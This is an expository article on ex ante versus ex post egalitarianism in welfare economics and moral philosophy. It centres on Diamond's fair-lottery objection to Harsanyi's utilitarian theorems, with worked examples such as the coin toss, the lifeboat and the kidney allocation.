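# Ex ante egalitarianism and the fairness of equal chances

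## Equal chances and equal outcomes

Ex ante egalitarianism is a view in moral philosophy and welfare economics about how to judge decisions whose results are uncertain. It holds that inequality between people's prospects, meaning what a policy offers each person before the results are known, is in itself bad or unfair. On this view, a policy that exposes everyone to a small risk of death is fairer than one that concentrates the risk on a few known people, even if both policies have the same expected number of deaths. The main rival view, ex post egalitarianism, is concerned with inequality between people's final outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

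The dispute goes back to 1967, when the economist Peter Diamond objected that John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism left no room for preferring a fair lottery to giving the good to one person outright. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) gives a standard illustration, in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, even though the toss saves nobody extra and one patient still goes without a kidney.

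The same puzzle arises for regulators. In *Inequality and uncertainty* (2006), Adler and Sanchirico imagine a decision maker who cares about inequality and must judge a new technology, such as the car or a vaccine, that makes most people better off but kills a few. Should she count it in the technology's favor that everyone was equally likely to be killed, or does it only matter that some people will die while the rest gain?

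### Prospects and two ways of judging them

A prospect lists each possible outcome of a policy with its probability. One person's prospect might be a 90 per cent chance of living and a 10 per cent chance of dying. A population's prospect lists what happens to everybody in each state of the world, where a state is one complete way the uncertainty could resolve. In a table with people as rows and states as columns, each row is one person's prospect and each column is one possible outcome for society.

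The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A fair coin toss for $10 or nothing has an expected value of $5. Many people would rather have $4 for certain, and economists call them risk averse about money. Formal work on fairness is mostly about well-being rather than money. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) makes the usual assumption that a person's expected well-being correctly measures how good a prospect is for that person. Some theories in this debate drop that assumption, but it is a sensible starting point.

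We can judge a policy ex ante, by people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves, or ex post, by what each person ends up with. A raffle in which everyone holds one ticket is equal ex ante but very unequal ex post.

Two principles do much of the work in what follows, and both look almost too obvious to need stating.

State Dominance says that if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however the uncertainty resolves, the option is at least as good. If one irrigation plan leaves a village at least as well off as another in both wet and dry years, it is at least as good a plan, however likely each kind of year is. Fleurbaey defends a principle of this kind by imagining an omniscient adviser who shares your preferences about outcomes and knows which state is the true one. You would follow the adviser's advice, and when one option is better in every state, you can work out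 what that advice would be.

According to ex ante Pareto, a policy is better if it offers everyone a better prospect. If a vaccine raises every villager's chance of surviving the winter from 90 to 95 per cent, offering it is better than withholding it.

### Three ways to lose one life in two

Suppose two people face two equally likely states. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. In the option called common fate, both live or both die.

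| Common fate | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the option called coin toss, exactly one person dies and a coin decides which.

| Coin toss | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the option called named victim, person 2 dies whatever happens.

| Named victim | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 |
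| Person 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each option has one expected death. Under common fate there is a half chance of two deaths and a half chance of none, while under coin toss and named victim exactly one person dies. The rows show that each person has a half chance of survival under common fate and under coin toss, whereas under named victim person 1 is sure to live and person 2 is sure to die. The columns show that only common fate treats the two people alike in every state, because the other two options always leave one alive and one dead.

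Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give more realistic versions of these choices. In one, a boat with four passengers is sinking and its lifeboat can safely hold two. The skipper can draw lots, so that two passengers live and two drown, or let all four aboard, with a 50% chance of the overloaded lifeboat sinking and drowning everyone. Each passenger has a 50% chance of dying either way, and the expected number of deaths is two, but only in the second option do all four share the same fate.

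Their other case compares equal chances with a milder form of the named victim. A hurricane may strike a country of two cities, with fifty people in each, and each city has the same probability, x/2, of being the one destroyed. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city, which reduces the risk there to zero but leaves the other city's at x/2, or split the budget so that every resident faces x/4. The probability that fifty people die is x/2 on either plan, so the government decides only who carries the risk. Gajdos and colleagues think equity plainly favours splitting the budget. They are less definite about the lifeboat. A society that dreads catastrophes will draw lots, one that values sharing a fate will let everyone aboard, and one that cares only about the expected number of deaths will have no preference.

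### Who objects to which option

Utilitarians care only about total well-being, not its distribution. All three options have an expected total of one life, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them.

Egalitarians care how people fare compared with one another, but under uncertainty they can make that comparison at two stages. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the difference as one of order. An ex ante egalitarian first works out how good each person's prospect is and then looks for inequality among those values. An ex post egalitarian first looks for inequality within each state and then weighs the states by their probabilities. So the ex ante egalitarian objects only to the named victim, because common fate and the coin toss both give the two people equal prospects. The ex post egalitarian objects equally to the coin toss and the named victim,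 because the gap between a living person and a dead one is the same whichever of the two dies.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This sounds egalitarian, and often recommends the same policies, but the reason is different. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, quote Derek Parfit, the philosopher who gave the view its usual form: the worse off have priority because they are "at a lower absolute level", and it is irrelevant that other people are doing better. A prioritarian who applies the extra weight to final outcomes is therefore as indifferent between the three options as a utilitarian. A death is equally bad whether or not the other person dies too, and each option has one expected death. (Fleurbaey counts this sort of weighted sum as a form of ex post egalitarianism. Where only life and death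 are at stake, though, it gives no reason to prefer a common fate. For that one needs a measure that responds to the gap between people.)

A prioritarian can instead apply the weight to people's expected well-being. The case with the named victim then ranks worst, because person 2 has the poorest prospect anyone could have. Stefánsson (2023), in *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances*, defends a similar but modest principle that if two people differ in no other relevant way, it is better to raise the survival chance of the one more likely to die. He argues that the standard ex post views, both prioritarian and egalitarian, cannot accommodate some plausible judgements that this principle supports.

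An egalitarian can care about both equal chances and equal outcomes. Larry Temkin, whom Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey discuss, compares two societies with the same large inequalities. In one, the family you are born into determines your position; in the other, a lottery at birth gives every baby an equal chance of each position. Temkin thinks both societies are substantially unfair, but the lottery society less so. Anyone who shares this reaction and also objects to unequal outcomes will rank common fate above coin toss, and coin toss above named victim.

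The two egalitarian concerns can conflict, though the three options don't show this. In a case that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey construct, Albert and Bob will both go blind without treatment. A safe treatment leaves Albert with a slight impairment (well-being 0.95) and Bob almost blind (0.65). A risky one cures one of them fully (1) and leaves the other blind (0.6), with an equal chance of each being cured. Total well-being is 1.6 under either treatment. The risky treatment gives each man an expected well-being of 0.8, so it is better for equality of prospects, but it leaves a gap of 0.4 between them instead of 0.3, so the safe treatment is better for equality of outcomes. Options whose only outcomes are life and death hide some of this conflict. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012) confirms that there are more ways to respect ex ante and ex post aims together when outcomes can take only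 two values than there are in general.

Each kind of egalitarianism also violates one of the two obvious principles. Fleurbaey's example against the ex ante kind is a change in the climate with two possible scenarios. In one, the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other, the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without the change. But since everyone might gain or lose, expected well-being may not fall for anyone. In that case, an ex ante egalitarian violates State Dominance by having to call the change harmless while admitting that its result will be terrible in both scenarios.

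One objection to ex post egalitarianism is that it can reject a policy that gives everyone a better prospect. Adler and Sanchirico describe a choice between two policies for a society of two people, Janet and John. The first policy gives each of them 400 units of well-being for certain. The second gives 900 units to one of them and nothing to the other, with equal chances. Each has an expected well-being of 450 under the second policy, so ex ante Pareto favours it. An ex post egalitarian who gives enough weight to the gap of 900 will still reject it. Adler and Sanchirico show that every social welfare function with some concern for equality conflicts with ex ante Pareto in some cases if it is applied ex post. They accept this conflict and favour the ex post approach.

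It is also unclear what it means for two people to have equal chances. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* points out that in almost every policy choice there are rival ways to pick out the members of the same population, and that ex ante Pareto and some principles of fairness are incomplete until they specify which to use. In the coin toss, if we describe the two people as "person 1" and "person 2", each has a half chance of survival. If we describe the same people as "the winner of the toss" and "the loser", their chances are one and zero, as with the named victim. Most people will feel that the second pair of descriptions is a cheat, but it is harder to say what is wrong with it. An ex ante egalitarian needs to explain this, because the whole contrast between the coin toss and the named victim depends on the choice of descriptions.

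### Equal exposure and equal prospects

So far "equal chances" has had only one meaning, because who survives is the only thing that varies in the three options, and survival counts the same for both people. In other cases it can mean equal exposure or equal prospects, and two people can have one without the other. They have equal exposure when they face the same probability of harm. They have equal prospects when their expected well-being is the same, counting gains and losses as well as the risk.

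Suppose a chemical plant exposes its owner and a neighbour to the same 1 per cent chance of dying in an accident. Without the plant, each would have a life worth 100; death counts as 0. The plant's profits raise the owner's life to 110 if he survives, and the neighbour gets nothing. The owner's expected well-being is then 0.99 × 110, or 108.9, and the neighbour's is 99. They face the same risk, but the plant makes the owner's expected well-being higher and the neighbour's lower than it would otherwise be. A worker at the plant faces a 10 per cent chance of death, and her wages raise her life to 110 if she survives. Her expected well-being is 0.9 × 110, or 99, the same as the neighbour's, although she is ten times as likely to die.

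An ex ante egalitarian as defined above cares about prospects, so equal exposure to a risk satisfies her only if whatever else people stand to gain or lose is equal too. Much of the work on risk equity assumes this condition. Gajdos and colleagues, like most earlier writers, consider only populations in which people differ in no relevant way except their exposure to the risk, and they note that a separate literature counts the benefits of policies as well as the dangers. The restriction is reasonable for passengers in a lifeboat, but much less so for the owner and the neighbour of a plant, who may not benefit from it equally.

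Adler (2008), writing on the regulation of health and safety risks, argues that regulators should describe each policy, and the status quo, as a probability distribution over whole lifetimes, including each person's income, health and length of life. The chance of an early death is then one part of a person's prospect, and its weight depends on what the rest of that life would have contained. By that standard, a policy that gives everyone the same probability of dying may still treat them unequally.

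## Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Diamond's preference for a fair lottery is a problem for utilitarians because it conflicts with one of their best arguments for judging outcomes by adding up people's well-being. It is not obvious why we should judge outcomes this way, but John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi argued for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), using a theory of rational choice under risk that was then about ten years old.

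### The aggregation theorem

That theory is expected utility theory. A person's preferences satisfy it if we can give each final outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. We can do this when her preferences obey four axioms. Three of them are completeness (she can rank any two prospects), transitivity (her rankings never run in a circle) and continuity (if she ranks one prospect between two others, some gamble between those two is better than it and another is worse).

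Diamond disputes the remaining axiom, independence. It requires that, for any prospects p, q and r and any probability α above zero, p is at least as good as q if and only if getting p with probability α and r otherwise is at least as good as getting q with probability α and r otherwise. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a half chance of tea and otherwise water to a half chance of coffee and otherwise water. The water is the same in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect your choice.

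Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, that the social ranking of prospects satisfies it too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The last assumption is a version of ex ante Pareto. It follows that there are weights w₁ to wₙ such that the social value of any prospect p is

W(p) = w₁U₁(p) + w₂U₂(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p),

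where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility. (Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describes social utility as "affine" in individual utilities, which means that the formula may also include a constant. The constant never changes the ranking.) Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, according to Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, but others have since supplied rigorous ones. They add that all the weights can be positive if we also assume that a prospect is better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Nothing so far makes the weights equal. For that we need a further assumption that people count equally.

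Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that shows where the adding comes from. Here is a simplified version for two people. Measure each person's utility from 0 to 1, and write V(a, b) for the social value of an outcome in which person 1 has utility a and person 2 has utility b. Set V(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two prospects:

- an equal chance of (a, b) and (0, 0)
- an equal chance of (a, 0) and (0, b)

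In both prospects, person 1 has a half chance of a and person 2 has a half chance of b. Neither has any reason to prefer one prospect to the other, so society must be indifferent. Since society also ranks prospects by expected utility, ½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b), so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

We still have to show that each part is proportional to that person's utility. An outcome has utility a for person 1 if she is indifferent between it and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If person 2 stays at 0 throughout, society must be indifferent too, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). By the same argument, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1). Writing w₁ for V(1, 0) and w₂ for V(0, 1), we get V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

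Independence lets us value each branch of a gamble separately. The value of (a, 0) is the same whether the other branch contains (0, b) or anything else, so we can multiply each branch's value by its probability and add the results.

If a and b are both 1, the two prospects are the common fate and the coin toss of the previous section. An ex post egalitarian will therefore object to the first step of the proof and blame the Pareto assumption. Diamond does not object to that step, because both prospects give the two people equal chances.

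There is also a dispute about whether the theorem is about well-being. The U's represent people's preferences between gambles and may not measure how well off those people are. Amartya Sen therefore dismissed Harsanyi's results as "representation theorems" with little ethical import. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting from a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless options. They show that any social observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate social states by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Diamond's objection does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because he attacks one of the theorem's premises.

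### One good and two people

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, published his objection as a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. In Epstein and Segal's presentation, a society consists of two identical people, and the government has one unit of a good that it cannot divide. It can give the good to person 1 outright, or it can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Write (1, 0) for the outcome in which person 1 has the good and (0, 1) for the outcome in which person 2 has it. Harsanyi's premises imply that the government should be indifferent between the two policies:

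1. (1, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 1), because the two people count equally.
2. By independence, a half chance of (1, 0) and otherwise (1, 0) is exactly as good as a half chance of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 1).
3. The first of these gambles is just the outright gift, and the other is the coin toss, so the gift is exactly as good as the toss.

We can also reach this result through State Dominance. However the coin lands, one person has the good and the other doesn't, and that is as good as the outcome of the gift.

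Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives people a "fair shake", as Bradley and Stefánsson quote him. Person 2 has a 50% chance of the good if the government tosses the coin and no chance if it doesn't.

Diamond can keep most of Harsanyi's premises. Each person's own preferences may satisfy expected utility theory, and it may be no better for one of them to have the good than for the other. He can also keep the Pareto assumption, since person 1 would rather have the good outright and person 2 would rather toss for it, so they have no unanimous preference between the two. He has to reject independence for the social ranking, because his planner thinks (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good but an even gamble between them better than either, and independence rules this out.

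Bradley and Stefánsson explore another way to favour the toss, by dropping expected utility theory for individuals as well. Suppose a patient values a half chance of a kidney at more than half the value of a certain one. Then two half chances can be worth more in total than one certain kidney, and a planner who simply adds up the value of people's prospects will toss the coin. She still violates State Dominance, but she need not care about inequality.

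### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument for utilitarianism, which he first sketched in 1953. Mongin and Pivato introduce it with the example of a poor person who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. We can't tell whether she is being impartial. We would have less reason to doubt her impartiality if she did not know her own place in the distribution, or anything else about herself that might sway her.

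So Harsanyi imagined an observer who must rank social policies without knowing which member of society she will be. She gives herself the same probability, 1/n, of being each of the n people. When she imagines being person i, she adopts person i's preferences, an assumption known as the principle of acceptance. If she and everyone else satisfy expected utility theory, she will rank policies by the average of people's expected utilities:

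W(p) = (1/n)(U₁(p) + U₂(p) + … + Uₙ(p)).

Critics have attacked most parts of this construction. John Rawls, who used a similar device, rejected the equal probabilities and any other use of probability to represent this sort of ignorance. Others doubt that anyone can set aside all her own preferences and still be a particular person making a judgement.

An observer with an equal chance of being anyone does not share Diamond's concern for equal chances. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) show this in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* by applying the theorem to a version of Diamond's example. The tables give the observer's probability of being each person in each outcome.

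| Gift to person 1 | Person 1 gets the good | Person 2 gets the good |
|---|---|---|
| Observer is person 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Observer is person 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

| Coin toss | Person 1 gets the good | Person 2 gets the good |
|---|---|---|
| Observer is person 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Observer is person 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

She has the good in the top left and bottom right cells. Her chance of being in one of them is 1/2 + 0 under the gift and 1/4 + 1/4 under the toss. She cares only about this total, so she is indifferent between them, even though under the gift her whole chance of having the good comes from her chance of being person 1.

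The equal chances in Harsanyi's argument are of little help to person 2. They represent the observer's uncertainty about who she is and, as Mongin and Pivato explain, come from a view about how to reason in ignorance, not from any value placed on equality. Person 2 knows who he is, and if the government gives the good to person 1, person 2 has no chance of getting it.

### Life chances and accidents of birth

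Grant and his colleagues repair the argument by distinguishing these two kinds of chance. They call the observer's imaginary chances of being one person or another "accidents of birth", and the risks people actually face "life chances".

They keep the principle of acceptance and assume that each individual obeys independence for life chances. The observer need only obey independence for accidents of birth, which are the only risks she faces as herself. They also assume that no policy under consideration is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, since nobody needs a thought experiment to reject the worse of two such policies. From these assumptions they derive a formula called generalized utilitarianism:

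V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ).

Here zᵢ is the observer's probability of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function. If every φᵢ is a straight line, this is Harsanyi's utilitarianism. If every φᵢ is concave, meaning it rises less and less steeply, the observer gives more weight to improving poor prospects than to improving good ones.

Suppose having the good is worth 1, lacking it is worth 0, and φ is the square root. Giving the good to person 1 for certain then scores ½√1 + ½√0, or 0.5. The fair toss scores ½√0.5 + ½√0.5, or about 0.71. A biased coin that gives person 1 a 90 per cent chance scores about 0.63. So giving person 2 even a 10 per cent chance is better than giving them none, though the fair toss is best.

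Grant and colleagues prove that the φ's are concave exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth, and affine exactly when she is indifferent between them. Harsanyi implicitly assumed this indifference by applying independence to every gamble the observer could consider, including gambles that trade a chance of being someone else for a chance of a different outcome. If she must treat the two kinds of chance as interchangeable, it can't matter to her whether person 2 has any real chance of the good.

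The diagnosis is neat, but it does not show that Diamond is right. An observer who prefers life chances is already an ex ante egalitarian, and the theorem gives other observers no reason to become one. It also allows the opposite preference. Grant and colleagues note that if people hate living with risk and the observer hardly minds it, she may want everyone's fate settled by the time they are born. She would then prefer accidents of birth to life chances, which would make her an "ex ante anti-egalitarian".

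She also faces Diamond's dispute about independence. She obeys the axiom when she considers who she might be. But if we fix her chance of being each person at one half and look only at how she ranks policies, she prefers the toss to either gift, as Diamond does, so her ranking violates independence.

The formula is also insensitive to inequality of outcomes. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) credit this objection to Fleurbaey in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*. Suppose the government could instead give both people a compromise that each finds as good as a 50% chance of the good. Both would end up with a utility of 0.5, whereas the toss leaves one person at 1 and the other at 0. Since each person's expected utility is 0.5 in both cases, the generalized utilitarian is indifferent between them, whatever the shape of φ.

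### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi's main reply was that society must meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he calls the axioms behind expected utility theory "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". In *Bayesian Decision Theory, Rule Utilitarianism, And Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem* (1979), he adds that maximizing expected utility is the only decision criterion consistent with rationality.

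Independence is easy to defend for a single person choosing between prizes. Heads and tails can't both come up, so the prize you would have had on tails should not change how good your prize on heads is. It is less clear that this reasoning carries over to a coin toss that decides which of two people gets a good. If person 1 wins, person 2 goes without, just as she would have if the good had been given to person 1 outright, except that she could have won. Her chance consisted entirely in what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Diamond thinks this matters morally and Harsanyi thinks it doesn't. Calling the axiom a requirement of rationality doesn't help, because they disagree about whether it applies to society.

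A better argument for Harsanyi is that a planner who prefers the toss knows that, however the coin lands, the result will be no better by her own standards than the gift she turned down. An omniscient adviser of the kind Fleurbaey imagines would tell her not to bother with the coin. Diamond's defenders can answer that winning the good in a fair toss is a different outcome from being handed it. They also need to explain why the planner should not toss again once the coin has landed.

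Still, a planner can give up independence without being incoherent in any other way. Epstein and Segal use a quadratic function of individual utilities to construct a social ranking that is complete, transitive and continuous. It ranks an option higher whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and it always ranks the fair toss above the gift. A planner who follows this ranking is irrational only if rationality requires her to satisfy independence.

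In 1975 Harsanyi also advised anyone who found a sum of utilities insufficiently egalitarian to give up the Pareto assumption and keep the axioms of rationality. Many ex post egalitarians do this. The advice does not help Diamond, because the three steps that lead to indifference between the gift and the toss do not use the Pareto assumption.

Harsanyi also denied that lotteries promote fairness, so a utilitarian can value them only for their effects, though these can be considerable. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. He said that a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against "partiality and oppression". A utilitarian can agree that a lottery guards against partiality and oppression,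 which are likely if sailors pick whom to drown, but Diamond's concern is the equal footing.

To separate the two, we can return to the hospital with one kidney and suppose that the doctor has no favourites and that nobody will ever learn how she chose. Tossing a coin would then prevent no corruption and reassure no one. On Harsanyi's view, she may as well give the kidney to whichever patient comes first in the alphabet. Many people will still think she should toss the coin. A utilitarian can suspect that they are carrying over a good habit from ordinary cases, where favouritism is a real danger, and this is hard to disprove. But he could say the same about almost any intuition that conflicts with utilitarianism, so it shouldn't count for much on its own.

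Harsanyi's last reply was that, even if chances mattered, nature has already provided them. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". One of his examples is a policy of randomly reassigning everyone's genes by genetic engineering. Few people would think that fairer than leaving the genes where they are.

Epstein and Segal agree about the genes. They suggest that, from a point of view before birth, a natural lottery has already taken place and a second lottery would add nothing. They don't prefer artificial lotteries to natural ones, and differ from Harsanyi only in thinking it desirable that there be a lottery of some kind. This seems right where people really have had equal natural chances. If a kidney by luck matches only one of two patients, the other has no obvious complaint that nobody tossed a coin.

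The reply proves too much, though, if "the great biological lottery" includes the chance of having been born as someone else. Any of us might then have been born into any position in any society, so a rigid caste system would give everyone as fair a chance as an open society. The two patients in the hospital are already who they are, and if the doctor gives the kidney to one of them without a lottery, the other never had a chance of getting it.

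## Whether preferring a lottery is consistent

Diamond's planner violates State Dominance, because she prefers the coin toss to an outright gift that is exactly as good however the coin lands. She might reply that, since the toss can't make things worse, she may use fairness to break the tie.

The trouble is that a preference worth having will usually persist even when acting on it means a small loss. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), describe a planner who can either give a good to person 1 or toss a coin between persons 2 and 3. The toss uses up a little of the good, so the winner gets, say, 0.99 instead of 1.

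| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Person 1 gets 1 | Person 1 gets 1 |
| Toss | Person 2 gets 0.99 | Person 3 gets 0.99 |

The planner doesn't mind who has the good, so the gift has the better outcome in both columns. But the gift makes one person certain to get the good and leaves the others no chance, while the toss gives two people a half chance each. If she cares about spreading chances and the loss from tossing is small enough, she will choose the toss, knowing that its outcome will be worse than the gift's however the coin lands.

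Bradley and Stefánsson reply that she cares about people's chances, which the table leaves out. The gift gives the three people chances of 1, 0 and 0, and the toss gives them chances of 0, ½ and ½. She can be indifferent about who gets the good and still care how the chances are spread. But in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson call a theory "thoroughly ex post" if it values each outcome without regard to how likely that outcome was. No such theory can favour the toss, so she must either let chances affect the value of outcomes or give up State Dominance.

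### Tossing again

Suppose she is choosing between two people, tosses the coin, and person 1 wins. She can now give the good to person 1 or toss again. Before the toss, she preferred tossing to giving it to person 1, and neither the people nor the good has changed. If she acts on the same preference every time, she will keep tossing and nobody will ever get the good.

The economist Mark Machina told a story about this in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Benjamin gets her to confirm this before the toss. He loses, and as she is about to give Abigail the treat, he reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to Abigail. She tells him that he has had his chance.

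Machina sides with the mother because he thinks past risks still matter. Giving Abigail the treat before the toss would have denied Benjamin any chance of it, but after the toss he has had an even chance and lost. Benjamin's argument works only if his mother has to ignore this difference.

Decision theorists use the word "consequentialism", which has another meaning in ethics, for the assumption that each choice must depend only on what can still happen. Machina objected that people who call planners like the mother inconsistent take this assumption for granted, although it is "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Separability, the idea behind independence, means that we can value each branch of a gamble without looking at the others. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's objection and accepts it as compelling.

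Bradley and Stefánsson give the mother a reason to keep to the result of the first toss. Suppose she tosses again only if Abigail wins. Benjamin then has a half chance of winning on the first toss and a quarter chance of winning on the second, so his total chance is three quarters and Abigail's is only a quarter. The chances stay equal if the mother plans from the start to toss twice and go by the second result, but she has no reason to do that, because one toss gives the children the same chances. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention another reason to keep to the result, which is that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won the toss.

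In the case with three people, once the coin has landed heads, the planner could still abandon the lottery and give the whole good to person 1, and 1 is more than 0.99. A myopic planner, who does whatever looks best at each moment, will do this and waste the toss. A sophisticated planner, who predicts her later choices and only adopts plans she will carry out, seems bound to foresee this and skip the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson think she can still toss it. If the chances benefited persons 2 and 3, she would destroy that benefit by ignoring the result, so she can expect to follow the result. This argument assumes that a chance is still worth something after its holder has lost, which many people doubt.

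A planner who uses lotteries will also refuse some free information. If she learns that a coin has landed heads before she has decided who gets the good on heads, she can no longer use that toss as a fair lottery. Her refusal seems sensible here, although decision theorists usually treat an aversion to free information as a sign of irrationality. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends the more general view that if someone values prospects in their own right, and not just as means to outcomes, we can't use her choices over time to prove her irrational.

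### Deciding before or after

Like Diamond's planner, other planners can make different choices depending on when they choose. Suppose two farmers, otherwise equally well off, share a stock of fertiliser. In a wet year, the whole stock is worth 3 units of well-being to farmer 1 and 1 unit to farmer 2. In a dry year, it is worth 1 unit to farmer 1 and 3 units to farmer 2. The value of any part of the stock is proportional to its size, and wet and dry years are equally likely.

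A planner who waits to see the weather and then equalises the farmers' gains will give a quarter of the stock to whoever can use it better, so each farmer gains 0.75. If she decides in advance and equalises their expected gains, she can promise the whole stock to whoever can use it better. Each farmer then has an even chance of gaining 3, an expected gain of 1.5, so both would want her to decide in advance. A utilitarian would give the whole stock to the farmer who benefits more, whether she decided before or after seeing the weather.

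Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that any rule satisfying linearity and Pareto optimality must be utilitarian. Linearity requires, roughly, that each person's expected utility is the same whether the planner chooses before or after the uncertainty resolves. Pareto optimality requires that the rule never pass up a gain for someone that would leave nobody worse off. Myerson also proved that only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives and concavity. Concavity is weaker than linearity and roughly allows the timing to matter as long as choosing early lowers nobody's expected utility.

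Myerson's first result implies that everyone who accepts Pareto optimality and rejects utilitarianism faces a similar problem to Diamond's planner, who judges differently before and after the toss. That difference alone is therefore not a sufficient objection to the planner. An ex post egalitarian can avoid the problem by always dividing the fertiliser so that each farmer gains 0.75, but she then violates ex ante Pareto.

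### Redescribing the outcomes

The planner can instead keep State Dominance and change the description of the outcomes, as the philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991). "Person 2 goes without after a fair draw" and "person 2 goes without, having had no chance" are different outcomes, and the unfairness makes the second one worse. The toss then has a better outcome than the gift whether the coin lands heads or tails, so State Dominance supports the toss. If unfair treatment also makes a person's life go worse, even a utilitarian can count it as a loss of well-being.

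The obvious worry is that redescribing outcomes makes consistency too easy to achieve. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Her preferences are circular unless we treat "tea when she could have had coffee" and "tea when she could have had water" as different outcomes. With enough freedom to redescribe, nobody can violate an axiom, so the axioms are empty. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, raise this kind of objection using well-known counterexamples from Sen, Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

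Broome answers that we may redescribe two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The tea drinker then needs a reason to care about what else was on the menu, while the planner has a reason to care about a fair draw if fairness matters. But this means we have to know whether fairness matters before we can tell what State Dominance implies. So Harsanyi can't use State Dominance to show that fairness doesn't matter, and Diamond's defenders can't use it as independent support for the toss.

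Redescription also creates a problem for expected utility theory, which normally requires the planner to rank every gamble over the outcomes, including gambles that yield one outcome for certain. No gamble could yield the outcome "person 2 goes without after a fair draw" for certain, because a draw he was certain to lose wouldn't be fair.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the ordinary expected utility rule and restrict what utilities people can have. He allows that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, may be right to call this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret. Stefánsson sees a choice between two packages, neither of which is correct for every purpose. A theorist who favours the toss and wants expected utility theory for both individuals and society has to include the unfairness in the description of the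 outcomes. Someone who rejects expected utility theory can describe the outcomes simply as who lives and who dies.

### Putting a value on chances

The planner could also count a chance of the good as a good in itself. A general result from *Fairness and risk attitudes* helps show when this would favour the toss. Suppose the good is $100, which can go to Ann or Bob, and the planner accepts ex ante Pareto. Each person's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that is as good for them as a half chance of $100. The planner's equally distributed equivalent is the sum that, if both had it, would be as good as one of them having $100 and the other nothing.

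If Ann and Bob have the same certainty equivalent, the toss is exactly as good as giving each of them that sum. The gift is exactly as good as giving each of them the planner's equally distributed equivalent. So the toss is better than the gift when the certainty equivalent is larger than the equally distributed equivalent.

| Ann and Bob's certainty equivalent | Planner's equally distributed equivalent | Better option |
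|---|---|---|
| $50 | $40 | Toss |
| $40 | $50 | Gift |
| $40 | $40 | Neither |

In other words, the planner has to be more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk. If Ann and Bob are not equally averse to risk, the toss is still better when the planner's figure is below both of theirs, and the gift is better when it is above both. If it is between theirs, the answer depends on how she combines their interests.

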